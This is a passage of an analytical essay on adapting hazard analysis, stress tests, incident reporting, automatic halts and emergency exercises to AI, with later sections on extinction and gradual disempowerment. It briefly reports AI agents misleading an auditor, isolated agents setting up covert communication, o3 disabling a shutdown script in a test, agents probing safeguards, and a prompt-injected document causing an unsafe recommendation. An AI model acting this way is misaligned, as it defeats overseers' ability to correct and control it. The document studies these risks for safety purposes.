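The most detailed trial for AI is Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He analyzed an imagined AI company whose research agent might leak secret code. Some of the weaknesses he found were technical, such as a memory reset that doesn't work. He also found human ones: staff might delay a shutdown because they are under pressure to finish their research, or the agent might persuade an auditor that a suspicious result is harmless. A test of the model alone could easily miss both of these human weaknesses. But Mylius worked from a published sketch, not a real company,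 and he recommends a trial with a developer's own information.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, went further and turned the results into rules that software can enforce. Their example is an agent that reschedules clashing appointments and, in doing so, tells a user's colleagues about a private medical visit. One rule blocks any email that contains details private to someone other than the recipient. The block sits outside the agent, so the agent can't bypass it. They had not yet built the system, but they tested a formal model of it. An automatic checker soon found leaks when the model lacked the rules, and found none with the rules in the limited sequences of steps it searched.

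They chose an agent with only three tools because it is hard to write exact safety requirements for a general-purpose one. STPA probably has the same limit. The water utility can list everything its agent can do, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs can take actions that no one included in the diagram. For instance, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents set up a message board in July 2026.

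Developers may also use AI to do the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and found that the tool introduces its own hazards, such as a report released with unresolved errors.

### Stress tests for losing an AI provider

Ford's stress test compares how long a company can survive without a supplier with how long the supplier needs to recover. The same sum works for AI. Suppose that a bank's AI model reviews 1,200 suspicious payments an hour. Staff can review 300 an hour without it, and 3,600 payments can wait before the bank starts to miss deadlines. If the model becomes unavailable,

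time to survive = 3,600 / (1,200 − 300) = 4 hours

The bank can use past outages to estimate the time to recover. IsDown, a company that monitors online services, counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026. They lasted 221 minutes on average, just under the four hours the bank can cope with. In February the average was 307 minutes (Tomas, 2026, *AI Systems Status Report February 2026*), which is over that limit. Many of these incidents only raised error rates or affected a single model, so the averages are a poor guide to how long a complete loss of service would last.

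They also hide the outages that matter most. One incident in January lasted more than 30 hours. If it had cut the bank off completely, the queue would have been over its limit for 26 hours and ended 23,400 payments above it. To get through an outage that long without the model, the bank would need enough staff to review 1,080 payments an hour, which is 90% of the model's work, and with that many staff it would have little need for the model.

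A bank could instead decide in advance to review only the largest payments during an outage, or sign up with a second provider. But on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at the same time, according to the OECD's automated summary, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026). Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* warns that providers may share clouds and network services, and that customers who all switch at once can overload the provider still running. The bank should therefore also run the test with both providers down.

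The figure of 300 payments an hour also needs checking. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* raises doubts about whether banks still have enough people with the skills to carry out the manual procedures in their plans. A bank could test the figure by switching the model off for an hour on a quiet day.

Ford's test exposed risky suppliers that its buyers had overlooked, but there is little evidence on whether companies that run such tests lose less in a real disruption. There is better evidence from finance, where regulators can act on the results. In 2009 the Federal Reserve tested 19 large American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Most did so from private investors within months.

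British regulators are moving toward something similar for AI. A parliamentary committee called for AI-specific stress tests. Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its tests of banks' operations and simulating whether AI traders would herd. The committee also wanted the government to place the major AI and cloud providers under financial regulators' oversight by the end of 2026. As of April, the government had not chosen any.

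The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of banks' operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test is mainly about cyberattacks and the disruption they cause, so a bank could pass it and still not know how long it can work without its AI provider.

Stress tests of this kind also rely on someone noticing the loss. If a model keeps answering but begins to approve fraudulent payments, no queue builds up to signal the failure, and the time to survive starts running before anyone knows there is a problem.

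### Reports of incidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and close calls, and NASA's analysts remove the names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA pays for the system but leaves NASA to run it, because few pilots would report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their license. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

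The system has collected about two million reports, and its alerts have led to many corrections of charts, procedures and equipment. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but better engines, radar and training contributed too, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the database can't show how often a mistake happens.

The main AI laws instead require companies to report, mostly only after serious harm. Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act also requires separate reporting for high-risk systems,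 which can include AI that helps control a water supply, but in 2026 the EU moved to postpone most of the rules for such systems until December 2027.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, even if no one is hurt, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such behavior. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

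Neither law would have helped in a case like the two airliners. A company whose agent almost floods a network with bad commands doesn't have to tell anyone if an engineer stops it in time. Most ordinary outages also fall outside both laws, probably including the bank's 30 hours without its model. A bank in the EU would have to report a major outage to financial regulators under separate rules, but the bank usually can't see what went wrong at the AI company.

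Collections based on news reports fill part of this gap, though near misses rarely reach the news. The OECD's monitor, which uses AI to sort articles, shows how unclear the categories still are. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) states that the outage did not affect critical infrastructure but still classifies it as a "limited incident."

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats, may be the closest thing AI has to aviation's exchange of warnings. The agreement might prevent an accident like TWA's among the members, but it doesn't include the hospitals and utilities that use the models. A confidential reporting system for AI would have to accept reports from their staff too, and be independent of both the developers and the agencies that can punish them. No one has shown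 that people would use it. Reporting a mistake protects a pilot's license, but most engineers have no license to lose and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Automatic halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest point. According to the official inquiry, a mutual fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion, at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought some of the futures and traded them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

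At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in these futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to rise. Trading continued elsewhere, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. Researchers still argue about how much the fund's program contributed, but the timing suggests that even a short pause can break a feedback loop between machines.

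Regulators later tightened the rules for the whole stock market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% the market closes for the day. The index triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, but did not fall 13% on any of them. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

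A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders rush to sell before it locks them in. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016. On the fourth day, the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes, reopened after a pause and hit the second about a minute later. Regulators suspended the rule that night. A working group of American exchanges and trading firms found no significant rush to sell before halts in March 2020, though it was judging its members' own system on four days of data. The wider gap between the American limits may have helped prevent such a rush.

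Market halts would also stop AI traders. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI agents responding to similar information could amplify price swings (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). Most other work by AI agents has no public price, so someone has to choose a different trigger for a halt. Xing and Lin's list of open problems includes signals that would halt agents or return them to an earlier safe state.

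Triggers are easiest to find for narrow jobs. The water utility could stop its agent after ten dose increases with no change in the sensor reading. In the example above, that would happen after 100 minutes, when the true level would be 1.3 milligrams per liter, well below the limit. For a large group of agents, useful triggers might be a sudden jump in messages between them or many agents making the same unusual change within minutes.

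False alarms limit how sensitive such triggers can be. If a monitor checks the agents every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will stop them by mistake about once a week. Staff may then raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. Companies would have to run a monitor on ordinary work for months to learn how often it raises false alarms.

A safe stop is also harder to define for AI agents than for a stock market, where a halt leaves every share with its owner. If an agent that controls chlorine dosing stops, the water still needs chlorine, so the pump has to return to a fixed setting and an operator has to take over. An agent that has sent half of a batch of payments can't simply undo them. Nobody can stop the agents of many companies within seconds, whereas an exchange can stop everyone who trades on it.

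Agents might also react to an approaching halt, as traders do. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish its tasks. This was a laboratory test of an older model, but it is a good reason to put the halt where the agent can't change it, as with Doshi and colleagues' email rule.

### Emergency exercises

Research on disasters suggests that exercises are good at finding weaknesses but that organizations don't always fix them.

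Several groups have held exercises on AI emergencies. In January 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, based on two exercises with companies in 2024. In a RAND game described in 2025, people playing senior US officials faced a wave of cyberattacks without knowing whether a foreign state or uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and their choice of response depended heavily on which it was.

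Breeden notes that in Britain, an AI task force of financial firms and authorities has published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI tools. Firms can test their plans against these scenarios. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England is also preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once. Coordination is a common problem in cascades, which tend to spread beyond any one organization's authority.

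American infrastructure operators have mostly been discussing what to do. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) gives 9 December as the release date for the results of another effort, which concerns AI-related cyber disruptions to services that people's lives depend on.

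Nearly all of this concerns attackers who use AI. Exercises on the failure of an organization's own AI are harder to find, although Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario that would work for one. In it, an AI assistant at a power company reads a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching operation. A tired operator accepts the recommendation because it looks routine, and other tools reuse the false information. The company then needs a way to work without the assistant, and a plan made in advance for whether the company or the AI vendor investigates.

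The most recent program for such operators is *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December. It draws on a year of research and addresses federal and state governments as well as companies. Its main proposal is to take established practices for introducing risky technology and apply them to AI in critical infrastructure now, before changes become too expensive. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern with AI, but with more at stake, because a faulty control system could cut off a town's power or water. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in.

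They also stress that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to run the power grid, while data centers need power, water and telecommunications. In an earlier article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky called for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI relies on. One useful exercise would simulate a blackout that also disables the AI tools operators use to restore power. It could reveal, before a real blackout, that operators have forgotten how to restart the grid without those tools. This is a strong case for acting early, but it rests on experience with other technologies. There is no evidence yet that utilities that follow such a program have fewer AI failures.

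### What developers would have to publish

Exercises need the least data from AI developers, because planners can start with an invented scenario. A utility can also do most of a hazard analysis of its own agent, and use its own records to set limits and halts. But it can't see how an update has changed the model, or test a halt for other companies' agents.

The most important number in the stress test has to come from the developer. Providers publish some of their outages, but they seldom disclose which clouds and network services they share with competitors, or how long they would need to recover from losing one. Each company also chooses which outages to report, so the absence of xAI incidents from IsDown's counts for January and February 2026 may be due as much to xAI's reporting as to its reliability.

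Hazard analysis of the most capable models and the study of near misses need the most work. Mylius found that developers' safety policies mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic search for hazards, and he wants developers to publish the method they use. He also suggests that they share the failure scenarios they find with governments, which could then use them in emergency exercises in place of invented ones.

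## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Engineers and regulators developed hazard analysis, stress tests and automatic halts for power plants, factories and markets. AI differs from all three, and some of the differences could make these methods misleading when applied to AI.

### Opponents that adapt

An AI agent pursuing a goal might look for a way around its safeguards, whereas an overheating transformer in a power grid doesn't try to get around the switch that protects it. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of dangerous actions. If an agent tries 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that can tell which action worked may then repeat it, so a failure rate measured on random faults is a poor guide to how long the safeguard will hold.

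Other fields also deal with adaptive opponents. Fraudsters change their methods when banks change their rules, and bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics without any goal. After American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell, but the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler (1993) found that terrorists turned to other kinds of hostage-taking. Network researchers also distinguish attacks from accidents. In the simulations by Hines and colleagues, losing the busiest nodes blacked out far more demand than losing random ones. The larger loss is the one to plan for if an agent can choose its target.

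The reply works for the methods but less well for the scale of the threat. Human saboteurs are few and fear arrest, and bacteria can't plan. AI agents could combine planning with large numbers, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did to some extent in July 2026. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, add that a deliberate opponent can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them, which a storm can't do. Companies therefore need to have skilled people try to defeat their safeguards, because a clean record in ordinary use is weak evidence that the safeguards will hold against an agent looking for gaps.

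### Old records and new models

Dobson and colleagues could study 14 years of outages on one power grid, but AI companies replace their models within months. If a model runs for six months without a system-wide failure, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/6 per month, so we can't rule out one such failure every two months. Fourteen years without one would lower the limit to about one failure in 56 months.

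Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI governance can't wait for such records. Organizations concerned with nuclear safety and pandemics built trust and common procedures over decades. With AI, the possible harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking, so learning from disasters may mean accepting too much harm.

Only some findings from the older research still hold when the model changes. Error correlations, recovery times and the rate at which agents pass on mistakes depend on the technology, so researchers have to measure them again for each new model. Findings that follow from how the parts are connected still apply. Two vendors that rent the same data center can fail together whichever models they run, and a server that receives more retries than it can answer will fall behind no matter what is sending them.

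A map of the connections shows a company where to look, but the company still has to test what happens there, because a connection can reduce harm as well as spread it, as Korkali's team found in power grids. For example, a new AI model that is better at catching errors could turn a handoff that used to spread mistakes into one that stops them.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans as a way to act without long records. A public authority would write scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. The authority would then look for gaps and overlaps, such as several companies counting on the same backup provider, much as hospitals counted on the same vehicles before Hurricane Katrina. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and companies would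 have reasons to keep their plans vague. Mengesha suggests that companies post financial bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

### One fault, one correction

Copies of a model share its faults, but a developer can also correct every copy at once. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues note in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies can modify AI systems far faster than people can learn new skills. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can replace it overnight, while a carmaker that recalls a million cars has to wait for the owners to bring them in.

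Whether this makes up for the shared faults depends on how soon someone notices them. Suppose an insurer employs 10,000 clerks and one in 100 has misunderstood a rule. If it takes 100 days to find and retrain those 100 clerks, they will have worked 10,000 days between them under the wrong rule. With 10,000 copies of a model that all misread the rule, the insurer reaches the same total in one day. The larger number of errors may make the problem more obvious, but a manager can't find it by comparing decisions, as they could with the clerks, because the copies all agree.

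A correction that reaches every copy at once can also introduce a new fault everywhere, as CrowdStrike's update did. And developers can't update copies of a model that other people have downloaded and run themselves.

Switching off a faulty model has limits too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If a model has already sent out thousands of wrong orders, other companies' systems may go on filling them after it is switched off. A data center may also run many customers' systems together, with no easy way to tell which one is causing trouble, as Jackson (2026) points out in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND. He recommends that operators develop ways to shut down one system without cutting off the rest.

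### Skilled people with time to act

Engineers improvised a recovery from the AWS outage, and boat captains evacuated people from Manhattan without a plan. The engineers and captains knew their systems well and had time to use that knowledge, but automation can deprive people of both.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that skills may begin to disappear before AI can replace them. A company that expects to automate a job in five years has little reason to train apprentices now, and young people have little reason to choose the trade. Once too few people can do the work, the company needs to automate it.

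Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the clinics introduced AI and 22% of the time afterward. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but a drop within months is worrying for any plan that relies on staff taking over when a system fails.

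Time may be the harder problem. If the number of affected systems doubles every minute, one faulty system becomes 1,024 in the ten minutes it takes an engineer to log on. If a rule slows the doubling to every two minutes, the engineer faces only 32. Jackson therefore recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in an hour. He also wants infrastructure operators to keep manual controls and the ability to restart without AI, even though this costs money and reduces efficiency somewhat.

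Automation can speed up the response as well. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that a cascade is only "too fast" relative to the tools available to stop it, and the five-second trading halt in 2010 worked without a human decision. But an automatic halt handles only situations that someone foresaw. AI agents might one day improvise as engineers do, although a responder built on the same model as the failed system could easily make the same mistake. For now, it is safer to preserve human skill through regular practice, because manual controls are of little use to people who have never operated them.

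### Disasters that leave no survivors

Investigators could question the operators of Three Mile Island and learn from what went wrong. Human extinction would leave no one to learn from it, so the fields that study cascades have no such case on record.

Their findings still help to show how much would have to go wrong. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the chance that a given danger leads to extinction as

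p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone. If c and g were 10% and e were 1%, p would be 0.01%. Research on blackouts and supply chains can tell us something about c and g, but very little about e.

A cascade through infrastructure seems unlikely to kill everyone. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains, people live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who argues that a cascade would cause extinction has to explain why no group of survivors could adapt. The paper also treats an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and a permanent loss of human influence over the future as existential outcomes, and each needs its own evidence. Even a society that has not recovered after a century might still recover later.

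Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues tried to describe how AI could deliberately cause human extinction, and he summarized their findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to continue the species. A combination of pathogens could kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves and AI would have to reach them. The team also found that a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. None of these scenarios could happen by accident. AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help, hide what it was doing, and keep operating without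 human support.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI system that had taken control could deal with survivors over centuries. This is a good answer to the argument that scattered people are hard to reach, but it assumes that the loss of control would be permanent. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether people could ever regain control than about whether isolated groups would survive the first disaster.

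### Can many smaller harms add up?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an existential catastrophe could result from a long series of smaller harms caused by AI, rather than from one overwhelming event. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, these harms weaken society until an event it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and distrust keeps governments from cooperating. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

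Earlier disasters can make later ones worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the 1977 runway collision of two airliners on Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert to Tenerife, where the airport became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway.

For harms to build up over decades, however, societies have to keep recovering only partly between shocks. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of reserves, each shock destroys 10, and it rebuilds 8 before the next. After 45 rounds of shock and rebuilding it has 10 left, and the next shock, no larger than the first, uses them up. If it could rebuild all 10 each time, it would survive any number of such shocks. Researchers could look for this pattern by checking whether institutions take longer to recover from each disruption than from the last.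 Kasirzadeh calls for simulations and monitoring of this kind, but doesn't estimate whether reserves are shrinking or how fast.

She also answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She writes that the modern world is far more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But most economies recovered, so the example supports her claim that harm can spread widely much better than her claim that it could be permanent.

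### Losing influence without a breakdown

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger that doesn't require anything to collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. People also have influence through voting and consumer choice, and the need for human work and thought supports that influence in ways that are easy to overlook.

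If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't. Laws could slow the change, but companies that profit from it can use their money to influence lawmakers and public opinion. Each of these systems would normally help correct the others, but all are under the same pressure. People could end up with no real say over their future, and perhaps without the means to live, even while the economy grows.

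The tools for studying cascades are of limited use when people hand work to AI step by step. No part stops working, so there is no outage to report, and "time to survive", which measures how long a system can keep going after a part fails, has no clear meaning. Rasmussen's account of work drifting toward the safety limit fits better, because each step seems reasonable to whoever takes it. An organization could test whether it can still reverse a decision to hand work to AI by taking a task back for a month and seeing what it can no longer do, although this wouldn't show whether a whole country could change course.

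Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, such as public opposition. People who feel threatened organize, strike and change governments, which could delay or redirect AI long before it took over most work. He doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off serious social conflict.

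History supports Jedlička's claim that people resist, but less clearly his claim that resistance will matter. Strikes have worked largely because employers needed the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to fade, so past victories are weaker evidence about a future in which AI can do the work. The two positions are easier to reconcile if timing decides the outcome, because opposition is most likely to succeed while people can still withhold something others need. Nobody knows how long that will last, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

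### Prevention or resilience?

Jackson expects AI accidents to become normal in Perrow's sense and argues that countries should compete to handle them well. When accidents stay inside the company that caused them, resilience mainly protects that company's profits. Resilience matters more as accidents spread through power grids, supply chains and information systems, because companies and countries are then harmed by other people's mistakes, even if they hardly use AI.

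Jackson's example is a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower costs from accidents. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader $95 billion. The leader then gains $5 billion a year and the follower $9.75 billion. If the follower starts five years late, it catches up about ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion, the follower catches up 405 years after the leader began. So a small advantage in resilience is worth a great deal only when accidents consume most of the benefits. The comparison also leaves out what resilience costs, and Jackson chose the 5% for illustration.

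Resilience may make unsafe development easier to justify. Jackson says he isn't arguing against prevention, but he also writes that resilience measures "support national racing to increasingly advanced AI capability." *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends resilience partly on the grounds that it is more practical than slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. Even if that is true, it could give governments a reason to put off the harder work. Similarly, the geographer Gilbert White warned in the 1940s that levees encourage people to build on floodplains, so a flood high enough to overtop them does more damage.

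In the formula for extinction risk, halving g through better emergency response also halves the overall risk p. But if developers feel safer as a result and accept twice the chance of a catastrophe, c doubles and p returns to where it was, and there would be twice as many catastrophes. No one has measured whether AI developers react this way.

Neglecting resilience has its own dangers. Mengesha argues that a society unable to cope with failures has to rely entirely on prevention, which will sometimes fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise recommends work on incident response and resilience, especially where prevention is difficult. Resilience can also make prevention easier. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes extreme cases in which authorities might have to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. If hospitals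 and water utilities could manage for a week without that infrastructure, officials would find it easier to order the shutdown in time.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on prevention, response and resilience together, because the first improvements in each are usually the cheapest. They add that money is better spent elsewhere when a line of defense is almost certain to fail. This is a strong reason to put prevention first against an AI system that could foresee and defeat plans for recovery. For ordinary accidents, resilience deserves a larger share of the money than it gets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

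If taxpayers fund all the backups, developers keep the profits from a risky release while others bear much of the losses when it fails. Liability rules, insurance or Mengesha's bonds could make developers pay for more of those losses, which would give them a reason to prevent accidents even as everyone else gets better at surviving them. But no payment after extinction or a permanent loss of control could deter developers, so governments would have to set limits for those risks before a release.
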